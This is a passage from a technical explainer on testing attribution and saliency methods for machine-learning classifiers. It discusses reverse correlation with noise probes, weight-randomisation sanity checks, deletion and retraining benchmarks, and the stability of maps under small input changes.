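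For the rippled line, the best straight-line model is $g(x) = x$, which is never off by more than 0.1. By the theorem, any straight-line explanation is therefore off by at least 0.1 somewhere. The explanation $11x$ is nearly perfect within 0.001 of zero, but at 0.5 it is off by about 5.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the bad neighbourhood may consist of inputs that nobody will ever give the classifier. And if $f$ is a weighted sum, $d$ is zero and the theorem rules out nothing. The paper's experiments are more informative about ordinary use. Han and colleagues trained networks on data about life expectancy and home loans, then changed the features that each explanation ranked as least important, which should hardly affect the prediction if the ranking is right. Which methods did best depended largely on how they changed the features. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated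 Gradients and gradient times input did best when they set the features to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when they added Gaussian noise.

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with LIME and Grad-CAM by removing pixels in the order given by each map and measuring the area under the curve of the falling probability, where a smaller area is better. On one network, RISE scored 0.108, LIME 0.122 and Grad-CAM 0.123. RISE builds its map from partly blacked-out images, so a test that blanks out pixels is similar to how RISE works. The result is good evidence about removing parts of an image, but weak evidence about small changes in brightness.

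Han and colleagues also recommend that a method should exactly recover any classifier that is as simple as the explanation. For a weighted sum of continuous features, SmoothGrad, C-LIME and the plain gradient return the weights $w_i$ and pass. The other methods return $w_i x_i$ and fail, so they advise against using those methods unmodified on continuous data. Masks can also miss a feature's effect because they try only two values of each feature. For example, $\sin(\pi x)$ is zero at both $x = 1$ and $x = 0$, so removing the feature at $x = 1$ would suggest that it has no effect.

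The criterion is reasonable for predicting the effect of a change, but it also rejects methods designed to answer a different question. In the earlier investment example, a method that returns each investment's contribution to the predicted capital fails the criterion, even though it correctly shows the investor where the money came from.

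## What has reverse correlation found in trained classifiers?

Reverse correlation needs only a classifier's labels, so researchers can apply it to a neural network, a collection of decision trees or a company's program that they can query but not inspect. Few researchers have applied it to trained classifiers, and their results range from recognisable digits to maps that do barely better than guessing.

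### A million noise images

Borji and Lin fed their digit network a million images of pure white noise and averaged the images that got each label. This gave one map per digit, and the digits from 0 to 7 were easy to recognise. When they fed the ten maps back to the network, it labelled every map correctly except the one for 8, which it labelled as 2. The network had labelled most of the noise images as 8, perhaps because an 8 shares so much structure with the other digits. The shapes began to appear after about 10,000 images, close to the earlier estimate of 11,000 trials for an image of this size, although that estimate assumed two equally common answers.

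Borji and Lin used the maps as templates to find out how much information they contain. They multiplied each test image pixel by pixel with each map, added up the products and chose the digit whose map gave the highest total. They did the same with noise maps from logistic regression, a classifier that computes one weighted sum per class, and with two sets of templates that did not come from noise.

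| Templates | Test digits labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 10% |
| Noise maps of the convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Noise maps of the logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Mean training image of each digit | 63.1% |
| Weights of the logistic regression | 83.8% |

The classifiers themselves reached 99.2% and 92.5%. The network's maps therefore carry some information about the digits but lose most of the network's ability to classify them. Averaging the training images would make better templates.

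The logistic regression is a useful check because its true weights are known, and its noise maps do much worse than those weights. This is probably partly because there are ten classes. With two classes, the classification image would be proportional to the difference between the two classes' weights. With ten, an image gets the label "7" only if the score for "7" is higher than the other nine scores, so the average noise mixes $w_7 - w_1$, $w_7 - w_9$ and the other seven differences. The proportions depend on which digits score close to "7" on noise, and these may not be the ones that score close to "7" on real digits.

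Borji and Lin also blended the network's maps into real digits to see whether the label would change. With a mixture of 80% map and 20% digit, the network gave the map's label 21% of the time, compared with 10% when they added no map. The mean training image at the same strength produced the intended label 99% of the time. So the network responds to the patterns in its noise maps, but much less than to the mean image.

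### Do recognisable maps mean human-like processing?

The maps did not look like digits for the logistic regression, for a multilayer perceptron, which connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer, or for a recurrent network, which reads the image as a sequence. Borji and Lin inferred from the contrast with convolutional networks that convolutional networks may extract features in the same way as the human visual system.

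Their own accuracy figures are a reason for doubt, because the unrecognisable maps of the logistic regression labelled nearly twice as many digits correctly as the recognisable maps of the convolutional network. A map's appearance is therefore a poor guide to how much information it contains. A good template may even have to look unlike a digit. The weights that best separate a 7 from other digits are large where the digits differ and can be close to zero along strokes they share, so an accurate picture of these weights would not look much like a 7.

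Another, simpler explanation for the recognisable shapes is that the sliding grids and pooling in a convolutional network tend to make adjacent pixels affect a score in similar ways, which should make the averages smooth and stroke-like. The other three classifiers have no built-in link between neighbouring pixels like this.

Results on photographs also weaken the inference. Borji and Lin trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs and ships, and its maps did not resemble the classes. If recognisable maps were a sign of human-like processing, these results would imply that convolutional networks process digits as people do, but not photographed objects. Borji and Lin suggest that the digits are better aligned than the objects in the photographs. That is plausible, but it would mean that recognisability depends on the data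 as well as on the network.

Another reported similarity to people is that the network's accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as a digit emerges from noise. Almost any accurate classifier would show a similar curve, because its accuracy has to climb from a low level to a high one. A real test of the similarity would need people to label the same noise images, so that maps computed from their labels could be compared with the network's.

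### Structured noise and photographs

White noise rarely contains anything like a stroke, so Borji and Lin also tried noise with more structure. They described all 60,000 training digits as sums of 960 Gabor wavelets, which are small striped patches with soft edges. They then reduced these descriptions to 250 components using principal component analysis, which finds the patterns along which data vary most. Giving the components random values produced images with faint, digit-like structure.

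The maps looked more like their classes, and their accuracy as templates rose from 25.8% to 35.5% for digits. On CIFAR-10 the maps also looked better, but their accuracy fell from 23.7% to 21.7%. (The mean training images scored 28.7%.)

Even the improvement for digits is hard to interpret, because the noise was made from the training images. If the probes were real digits, a network with 99.2% accuracy would sort them almost perfectly, and averaging the images with each label would give nearly the mean training images, which score 63.1%. Any other accurate classifier would produce much the same averages, whatever features it used. Structured noise lies between white noise and real digits, so some of the extra accuracy may come from the data instead of the network. This doubt applies more strongly to a further experiment, in which Borji and Lin used briefly trained image generators to make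 probes containing faint digits. About 100 of these probes were enough to produce recognisable maps.

Research on human listeners offers a cleaner comparison. *FastACI*, a toolbox for reverse correlation in hearing, includes data from 12 people who each completed 4,000 trials in each of three kinds of noise, judging whether they heard "aba" or "ada". The test was how well a model fitted to some trials predicted the answers on others. Predictions were 8.1% above chance with white noise, and 11.8% and 13.3% above chance with two kinds of noise that had stronger slow fluctuations in loudness. A map's score on this test depends only on how well it predicts the listener's answers, whether or not it resembles the words.

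Structured noise doesn't guarantee enough probes for every class either. Borji and Lin also used it on a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. The network labelled 484,047 of a million probes as bags and only three as sandals, so the average for sandals is little more than noise.

This problem became severe with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Borji and Lin gave a million structured probes to each of seven networks that others had trained on ImageNet, then used the resulting maps to classify 50,000 photographs. The maps from ResNet-152, a 152-layer network, did best, labelling 0.18% of the photographs correctly, compared with 0.1% by chance. ResNet-152 had assigned none of its probes to 564 of the 1,000 classes. Two other networks gave all million probes the same label, and the maps from another two scored below chance.

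The networks were trained on 224×224-pixel images, but the probes measured only 32×32, which kept each run to about two minutes. Borji and Lin expect larger probes and more of them to improve the results. But if a class is still missing after a million probes, its probability is very likely below three in a million, so collecting 1,000 examples would take over 300 million probes. For ResNet-152, that means at least 12 hours of computing at the small size and roughly 25 days at full size, which has 49 times as many pixels. A rarer class would take longer. Starting from an ambiguous base image would be a better way to get examples of missing classes.

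### Averages for single units

Reverse correlation can also describe a single unit in a network, as physiologists use it to describe a neuron. Borji and Lin recorded how strongly individual units responded to a million random patterns, then averaged the patterns according to the responses.

For first-layer units, the averages matched the learned weights. Each of these units has a single template, so the match confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold. In deeper layers the averages showed structures such as oriented edges, but there is no single list of weights to compare them with, and an average may mix several templates. In the CIFAR-10 network, some units were "dead" with ReLU, so Borji and Lin switched the convolutional layers to tanh, an S-shaped function that also passes on negative values. These results therefore describe a less common type of network.

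### Classifiers without a useful gradient

*Probing machine-learning classifiers using noise, bubbles, and reverse correlation* (Thoret, Andrillon and colleagues, 2020) tried the approach on three different kinds of classifier. The first was a convolutional network that recognised digits. The second was a support vector machine that distinguished speech from music by comparing each recording with training examples near the border between the two classes. The third was a random forest, a large group of decision trees that vote, which identified sleep stages from neurophysiological recordings.

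Reverse correlation has its clearest advantage over gradient methods on the random forest. Each tree splits its inputs at thresholds, such as whether a feature is above 0.3, so even the forest's scores have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and a saliency map would be blank. Noise strong enough to cross the thresholds still changes the forest's output.

The method uses noisy versions of the training examples or, if these are unavailable, artificial probes. The noise can be additive or a Bubbles mask. Thoret and colleagues distinguish discriminative information, the parts of the input that carry the most weight in the decision, from represented information, the features most representative of a class (called "canonical" in the preprint). For a network that tells 3s from 8s, the left side of the digit is discriminative, while the represented pattern for "8" could be a whole 8, including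 the curves on the right that a 3 also has.

In *PROISE*, the code library for the method, Thoret obtains discriminative maps from Bubbles masks and canonical maps from additive noise, but the mathematics doesn't support this division. If the network computed a weighted sum, additive noise would recover the weights that decide between the classes. The curves on the right that the classes share could have weights near zero and vanish from the supposedly canonical map. Bubbles would miss the gaps in a white 3, as RISE would, although those gaps help to decide the label.

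Thoret and colleagues found the extracted features easy to interpret in all three cases, and reported that their method could match state-of-the-art explanation methods on convolutional networks. This is encouraging for anyone with only black-box access to a network. The support is weaker for the results on sleep stages and on speech and music, because they compared their method with others only on convolutional networks, and a map can be easy to interpret without being faithful.

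### Explaining a classifier that fails on new speakers

Thoret, Andrillon and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis*, applied reverse correlation to classifiers that detect sleep loss from speech. They recorded 22 healthy women reading from *The Count of Monte Cristo* in three sessions after a normal night and three more after two nights of at most three hours' sleep each. They cut the recordings into 15-second pieces and trained support vector machines to classify each piece as recorded before or after the short nights.

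Each piece had 22,528 features describing how its sound energy varied over time and frequency. The researchers reduced these to 250 components for a classifier trained on all the speakers and to 30 for classifiers trained on one speaker each. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the proportions of "before" and "after" pieces that a classifier gets right, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

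| Training data | Test data | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All speakers | Random quarter of the pieces | 0.77 |
| All speakers but one | The remaining speaker | 0.56 |
| One speaker | Random quarter of that speaker's pieces | 0.86 on average |

The classifier scored 0.77 when the test pieces were selected at random, but only 0.56 on new speakers, which is little better than guessing. With random selection, the training data includes speech from the same women before and after the short nights, so the classifier can learn how each woman's voice changed. A standard set of 4,368 speech features also gave 0.56 on new speakers, so the unusual choice of features probably doesn't explain the low score.

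To explain the classifiers, Thoret and colleagues gave each one between 9,800 and 20,000 probes, with random variations in the reduced components, and subtracted the average "before" probe from the average "after" probe. They called the result "discriminative information" and noted that they had previously used the term "represented features". Because the terms are still changing, a reader can learn more about such a map from the type of noise used than from its name.

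They had trained each classifier 50 times on different random selections of the data, which let them check whether the maps agreed. The average correlation between maps was 0.91 for single speakers but only 0.20 for the classifier trained on everyone, and they declined to interpret that classifier's map. Considerable agreement was to be expected for single speakers, because any two selections shared about three quarters of their training pieces and all the maps for one speaker were combinations of the same 30 components.

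The maps for individual speakers varied mainly in loudness changes and timbre. The loudness changes occurred between 2 and 8 times a second, the rhythm of syllables and phrases. The classifiers associated short nights with less of this variation in some speakers and more in others, so some voices became flatter and others more animated. Timbre depends on resonances in the throat and nose. Thoret and colleagues speculate that tiredness impairs control of speech and that inflammation alters the resonances, but they did not measure either effect.

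The opposite changes in rhythm help explain why the classifier failed on new speakers. Like petal size in the iris example, rhythm can be a good clue for each speaker but point in opposite directions for different speakers. The classifier can't determine which direction applies to a new speaker.

Even a faithful explanation of the classifier trained on everyone is therefore of little use to a doctor, because that classifier learned almost nothing about sleep loss that applies to new speakers. The classifiers trained on single speakers are more useful to explain, because the differences they learned also held in the test pieces. But those pieces were chosen at random from the same sessions as the training pieces, so high accuracy doesn't show that a classifier would work on another day.

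It is also uncertain whether sleep loss caused the differences. All the "before" sessions took place on one day and all the "after" sessions on another. Thoret and colleagues found that classifiers distinguished sessions from different days better than sessions from the same day, and concluded that the classifiers had detected sleep deprivation. But ordinary day-to-day changes in a voice could produce the same result. A comparison group that slept normally throughout would help to separate these changes from the effects of sleep deprivation.

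The position of a speaker's map on the rhythm dimension had a correlation of −0.44 with how sleepy she said she felt, while the timbre dimension showed no significant correlation. This is weak evidence, as there were only 22 speakers. The Bayes factor for the rhythm correlation was 1.34, meaning that the data were only about a third more likely if there was a correlation than if there was none. The two vocal changes are best treated as hypotheses for a larger study.

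### Transformers and text

Few researchers have used reverse correlation on transformers. In November 2026, Lin, Qin and colleagues reported a related experiment in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*. (This is a different Lin from Borji's co-author.) They fed white noise to eight models from the DINO family, which learn from images without labels. They studied the models' internal features instead of output labels, looking at the keys that the last layer computed for each image patch.

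The features formed smooth waves and other regular patterns across the image, even though neighbouring patches should have had unrelated features, because the pixels were independent and the patches did not overlap. The patterns were faint in the original DINO but strong in its successors, DINOv2 and DINOv3. To see what stayed the same from one noise image to another, Lin and colleagues compared the average response to four images with the average response to four others. This method is almost the reverse of a classification image, which keeps only what changes with the noise. Since the noise had the same statistics everywhere, the recurring part could depend only on a patch's position.

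In one version of DINOv3, 2% of the feature directions, identified from noise alone, held 65% of the variance on natural images. This interfered with a standard method of locating objects by grouping patches with similar features. Scaling those directions down raised the proportion of images with a correctly located object from 42.5% to 68.1% on one collection of photographs. This is stronger evidence than a recognisable picture, because the researchers used a finding from noise to measurably change the model's behaviour on real images.

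*UNBOX* (2026) uses a language model's feedback in place of gradients to find verbal descriptions of what an image classifier responds to, without access to the classifier's weights or training data. A phrase can name a concept that appears anywhere in a photograph, whereas a noise map from reverse correlation is tied to fixed pixels. But the search can return only descriptions that the language model proposes, a restriction that white noise doesn't have.

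Additive noise suits audio classifiers as well as image classifiers because sound, like pixel brightness, varies continuously. Words do not, so noise cannot be added to them directly. A text classifier turns each word into a list of numbers, and an experimenter could add noise to those, but only with white-box access. The resulting numbers would usually not correspond to any real text, so the classifier's response to them might reveal little about real sentences.

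The natural alternative is to hide words at random, as in Bubbles or LIME. A ten-word sentence has only 1,024 possible masks, so an experimenter can often try them all. But a word's average effect can be misleading. Suppose a classifier of film reviews gives "not bad" a score of 1, "bad" alone −2, "not" alone −0.5 and neither word 0. Averaged over the four masks, the presence of "bad" lowers the score by 0.25. Yet "bad" raises the score by 1.5 when "not" is there and lowers it by 2 when it isn't. These two effects largely cancel in the average, as opposite templates do in a classification image, but comparing pairs of words would reveal them.

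Replacing words instead of hiding them keeps the sentences complete and can show which alternatives would change the label. It also needs far more probes, because with 50,000 possible words in each of ten positions, there are 500,000 effects to estimate instead of ten. An experimenter can restrict the choice to words that fit the context, but the words in the probes are then correlated, so the averages partly reflect which words tend to occur together in the language as well as how the classifier responds to them.

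## Do attribution maps depend on what the model has learned?

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. It uses no classifier or training data, yet its output can look much like a saliency map, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). If a method produces the same map whatever the network has learned, the map cannot explain why the network assigned a label. Researchers can't tell whether this is the case just by looking at the map, so they have devised tests that change the network or the image and check whether the map changes too.

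### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and computes the map for the same image again. They began with the layer that produces the scores and worked down towards the input, in 17 steps for Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of them right. It can do this only by memorising, so on new images it is no better than guessing. If someone shuffled the diagnoses in a collection of CT scans and the maps stayed the same, those maps could not have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

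Adebayo and colleagues used several measures to compare two maps, including rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM). Rank correlation is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. SSIM compares the maps as images, patch by patch.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, the version of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, hardly changed even when no trained weights were left, and the same was true of its combination with Grad-CAM. When the model was trained on shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation map did change, but it still marked most of the digit.

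In maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized. The rank correlation stayed high when the maps showed absolute values, but with the signs kept, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline stays visible because both methods multiply by the input. If the stroke of a digit has a brightness of 1, the background has a brightness of 0 and the gradient consists of random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, the absolute product averages 0.8 on the stroke and is exactly 0 everywhere else. The map therefore shows the digit even though the gradient contains no information about it.

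The architecture can also produce visible edges in a gradient map, even when the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3×3 grid of weights over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. In an evenly bright region, all the ReLUs are in the same state, so the gradient is the same at every pixel. At an edge, some are on and others off, so the gradient changes.

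### What the randomisation tests measure

Later studies disputed several of these verdicts, and two compared further methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that LRP maps also still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks of the network were randomised, while a modified version of LRP lost much of it. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that all those that leave the ordinary gradient calculation unchanged respond to random weights.

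The choice of task also matters. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so even a random network may respond to it. The correct map for the random network would then resemble the correct map for the trained one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks without this problem. In one, each image contained two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network was about 77% accurate. Guided backpropagation marked both photographs when the network had random weights, and the espresso when it was trained. In another task, some images contained a digit and a rectangle or circle. The map marked the digit if the network had learned to name digits, and the added shape if it had learned to name shapes.

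Guided backpropagation therefore depends on the trained weights in some tasks, so one failed test is not enough to call a method independent of the model. However, Yona and Greenfeld relied on example maps, and their result doesn't show that the method is reliable for ordinary photographs, where its maps changed little even when all the weights were randomised.

The order of randomisation is another problem. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, pointed out that starting at the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no random layer above them can make the network respond to it, so a faithful map has to leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to survive. Their theorem covers two equally large groups of units connected to a unit above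 with random weights, where one group's activations are at least ten times as large as the other's. When the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. Even less changes in networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input unchanged past the layer. After randomising one layer of such a network, Binder and colleagues found that the 1,000 class scores still correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map could stay similar too.

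Then there is the measure of similarity. SSIM multiplies a comparison of average brightness by this factor:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

For a patch of the two maps $A$ and $B$, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is close to zero. The test counts low similarity as success, so a method that ignores the network and returns random numbers would get an excellent score. The plain gradient is noisy, and part of its good result may come from that noise.

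Binder and colleagues also found that the randomisation test's results conflict with other evidence. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the highest-ranked regions with blurred copies and measured how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. This ranking was almost the reverse of the one from the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to detect whether the weights affect a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

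Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One repair averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, and randomises from the input upwards. This narrowed the largest gap between methods from about 0.50 to 0.46 in SSIM for one network and from 0.38 to 0.34 for another, so noise explained a part of the gap but not most of it. The other repair drops the comparison of maps altogether. It measures how disordered the values in a map are, using the entropy of their histogram, and checks whether the disorder grows once all the weights are random:

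$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $\xi(e)$ is the entropy of the original map and $\xi(\hat e)$ is the entropy of the map for the random network. A method that always returns noise would score about zero, as it should. But the score assumes that a faithful map of a random network must look more disordered, and the edges in the one-layer example are a reason to doubt this. Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and none was consistently best.

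Researchers still use the test, with some of these corrections. *Playing the Network Backward* reports similarity after randomising all the layers and deliberately omits SSIM. Complete randomisation also answers the objection about order, because no trained layer remains. But the random network's output no longer depended on which image regions were visible, so the black-box methods LIME and KernelSHAP returned blank maps, and the paper had to set their similarity to zero by convention.

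### Deleting the pixels that a map ranks highest

Deletion tests change the image and leave the network as it is. They remove the pixels a map ranks highest first, as Petsiuk and colleagues did with RISE, and plot the network's probability for the class as pixels are removed. A smaller area under this curve indicates a better map. Insertion tests start from an empty image and restore the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

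The network's training photographs had no masked patches. A black patch in the middle of a dog hides part of the dog but also adds four sharp edges and a dark square, and either change could lower the score. Blurred patches look less strange than black ones, but they also remove less information.

ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a benchmark by Sara Hooker and colleagues, removes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from the training and test images, then trains a new network on the altered training images. Because the new network is trained on images with missing pixels, a loss of accuracy means that the removed pixels carried information about the label. In this test, several attribution methods did about as well as a random ranking, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026).

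However, because ROAR retrains, it tests a new network instead of the original. Suppose two features are exact copies of each other and the original network uses only the first. A correct map ranks the first feature highest. When that feature is removed, the new network learns to use the copy and loses no accuracy, so the correct map scores poorly. ROAR therefore measures where the data contain information that nothing else can replace, and an engineer who wants to know what the original network does may get the wrong answer. The removed pixels can also reveal the label. If a map marks exactly the strokes of a seven, blanking them out leaves a hole in the shape of a seven, which a new network can learn to recognize. Retraining for every method and every proportion of removed pixels also takes a lot of computation. ROAD, a later test, skips the retraining and fills the holes with values closer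 to those in real images.

The September 2026 breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues shows how much the filling matters. They compared seven kinds of saliency map on 116 test cases, using a vision transformer that classifies scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They hid patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with a fixed value: "black" or "white", both far outside the range of real scans, or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, dropped the patch from the transformer's calculations. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for some of the rankings.

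| Ranking | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scores within about 0.01 of a random ranking, probably because the patches are so unlike a real scan that they ruin the prediction wherever they are placed. With attention masking, the same Grad-CAM maps score far better than random, so testing only with black patches would have made them look worthless.

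Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the protocol, but their results support a weaker claim. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights across layers with gradients, are the top two methods in all four columns. Their order varies, but their confidence intervals overlap in every column. The order also changes when counting only the first 30% of the patches, where Gradient Attention Rollout scores 0.110 and Grad-CAM 0.117.

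Comparisons between maps also depend on whether each map is specific to one class. Maps made from attention weights alone are the same for every class. To make the gradient-based maps comparable, Poolpol and colleagues averaged them over all three classes, using absolute gradients. This raised Grad-CAM's area from 0.336 to 0.475, not far below the 0.512 of a random ranking, so much of its advantage came from being specific to one class. The classifier was right in only 57% of cases, so the results may not carry over to better classifiers, although a map can be faithful to a poor classifier too.

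Deletion scores are even harder to compare between networks. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained some networks in the usual way and others by supervised contrastive learning, which teaches a network to represent images of the same class similarly. On photographs in 50 classes, the area under the deletion curve for Grad-CAM was 0.17 with the usual training and 0.10 with contrastive training. Arrighi and colleagues caution that the maps of the conventionally trained network are not necessarily less faithful. The contrastive network may cope better with damaged images, which would make the test more reliable. The difference could also arise if one network lost confidence faster regardless of which pixels were deleted. Testing both networks on images with pixels deleted in random order would help to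 tell these explanations apart.

### Adding a constant to every image

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, built pairs of networks that compute the same thing from differently encoded images. The first read digits with brightness values from 0 to 1. For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate:

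$$b_2 = b_1 - w \cdot m$$

Here $m$ is the image added to every input, in this case −1 at each pixel. Both networks gave the same scores for every digit and had the same gradients, so we would expect their maps to be the same.

Gradient times input can give a pixel different attributions in two networks that compute the same output. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.8, its weight is 2 and the constant is 0, so the sum is 1.6. In the second network, the pixel is shifted down by 1 to −0.2, the weight is still 2 and the constant is 2, so the sum is still 1.6. Gradient times input gives the pixel 1.6 in the first network and −0.4 in the second.

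The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks. Gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different maps. SmoothGrad gave identical maps only when the method it averaged did. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gave identical maps under the uniform shift because the value of black moved from 0 to −1 along with the images. When Kindermans and colleagues added a chequered pattern instead, the method failed and the pattern appeared in the map.

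The baseline causes this apparent manipulation of the map. The chequered case defined "black" as the lowest pixel value in the dataset, repeated across the image, which no longer encodes a black picture. If the baseline receives the same pattern as the images, both ends of the path move together and Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions as before. This matters in practice because many programs subtract the average brightness from every image before classifying it, so a baseline of zeros means average grey instead of black.

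Guided backpropagation passes this test but fails the one with random weights. The two tests measure different things, so passing one is no evidence about the result of the other.

### Small changes to the image

A map can also change when the image hardly does. Attacks on attribution methods search for a slight alteration to the image that changes the map as much as possible without changing the label. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ shows why such alterations exist. At $(1, 0.99)$ its output is 1 and its gradient is $(1, 0)$. At $(0.99, 1)$ the output is still 1, but the gradient is $(0, 1)$. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline flips in the same way, while the Shapley values only move from $(0.505, 0.495)$ to $(0.495, 0.505)$. The gradient is correct at both points because the function does switch from one feature to the other, so a map that hid the switch would be more stable but less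 accurate.

In *Rethinking Robustness* (December 2025), Kiourti, Singh and colleagues address whether the map or the network is at fault when similar images produce different attribution maps. They argue that two images can look alike to a person but differ a great deal to a network. When they added random values between −0.05 and 0.05 to an image's pixels, the network mislabelled about half of the copies, and with a limit of 0.06 it mislabelled 85%. They therefore compare maps only between images that are close to each other and get the same label and similar classifier scores. For each image, they train a small generator to produce such neighbours, then measure the average distance between the maps.

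They tested this on digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, using a well-trained and a badly trained network for each. Their measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks. An older measure of stability did not, and for small photographs it ranked Integrated Gradients last with the well-trained network and fourth with the badly trained one.

That is an improvement if the aim is to judge the method separately from the network, but a network can give two inputs the same score for different reasons. The points $(1, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1)$ have the same output under $\max(x_1, x_2)$, so the new measure would treat them as similar and penalise the gradient for correctly switching from the first input to the second. A method that always returned the same map would also get a perfect score. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second steadiest method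 but had the lowest fidelity. They measured fidelity by setting random groups of pixels to a baseline and correlating the drop in score with each group's total attribution. SmoothGrad's low fidelity is partly a result of this measure. For a weighted sum and a baseline of zero, the drop is the sum of $w_i x_i$ over the group, which favours gradient times input over SmoothGrad.

Other researchers change the network to make its maps steadier. *SAM* (2020) had already found that classifiers trained to resist small malicious changes gave more consistent maps when a method's random seed varied. In March 2026, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi combined this adversarial training with a blurring step inside the network, in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. Their starting point is a bound for a network with one unit, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$:

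$$\lVert \nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x) \rVert \le \sup|H''| \; \lVert w \rVert^2 \; \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

The less the function $H$ curves and the smaller the weights are, the less the gradient can change between two nearby images. (The bound gives no guarantee for a ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero.)

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and more stable under added noise, and blurring made them more stable still. However, the maps became less stable by another measure, relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the classifier scores. The table gives this measure for the plain gradient; lower values are better.

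| | Usual training | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images: accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Clothing images: output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10: output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette: accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette: output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

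Blurring repaired some of the damage, but the usual training still did better on all three datasets. A median filter in place of the blur beat the usual training on two of them. Accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten easy classes. The 65 people in a user study preferred the new maps, but these maps explain a different classifier, so they don't help someone who has to explain one already in use.

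### When methods disagree about the same decision

In the MRI study, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had the same area under the deletion curve, but their maps looked noticeably different for scans without a lesion. Many orders of deletion can produce the same area. For example, if a network needs both of two regions, removing either one first lowers the score equally.

Some disagreements between methods need no resolution, because the methods measure different things or use different baselines. Disagreement is more worrying when two methods are supposed to measure the same thing, such as which regions would lower the score most if removed. Covering the regions each method picks and running the network again can then decide between them, though the result also depends on what fills the covered regions. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because gradient times input and Integrated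 Gradients can both show the outline of the bird even when the network's weights are random.

### Could a classification image pass these tests?

A classification image is computed only from a network's answers, so new weights should produce a new image. If the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and is tested with white noise, the image is proportional to the template formed by the weights. Two unrelated templates with 784 pixels typically have a correlation within about 0.04 of zero, so their images should be nearly uncorrelated too.

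Passing the test would mean little on its own, because an experiment with far too few trials produces pure noise and also passes. Binder and colleagues found the same weakness in SSIM. A fair test needs a second classification image of the same trained network, made with fresh noise. At 14 trials per pixel, the two images should have a correlation of about 0.9, compared with roughly zero for a network with random weights. With noise built from only 50 patterns, chance correlations grow to about 0.14, and smooth noise makes any two averages look alike.

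To find out how much of the digit-like shapes in Borji and Lin's noise maps came from the architecture alone, an experimenter could randomise the weights and repeat the million trials. But a random network may give nearly every probe the same label, and the experimenter would then have to use the scores instead, or split the probes at the median difference between two scores.

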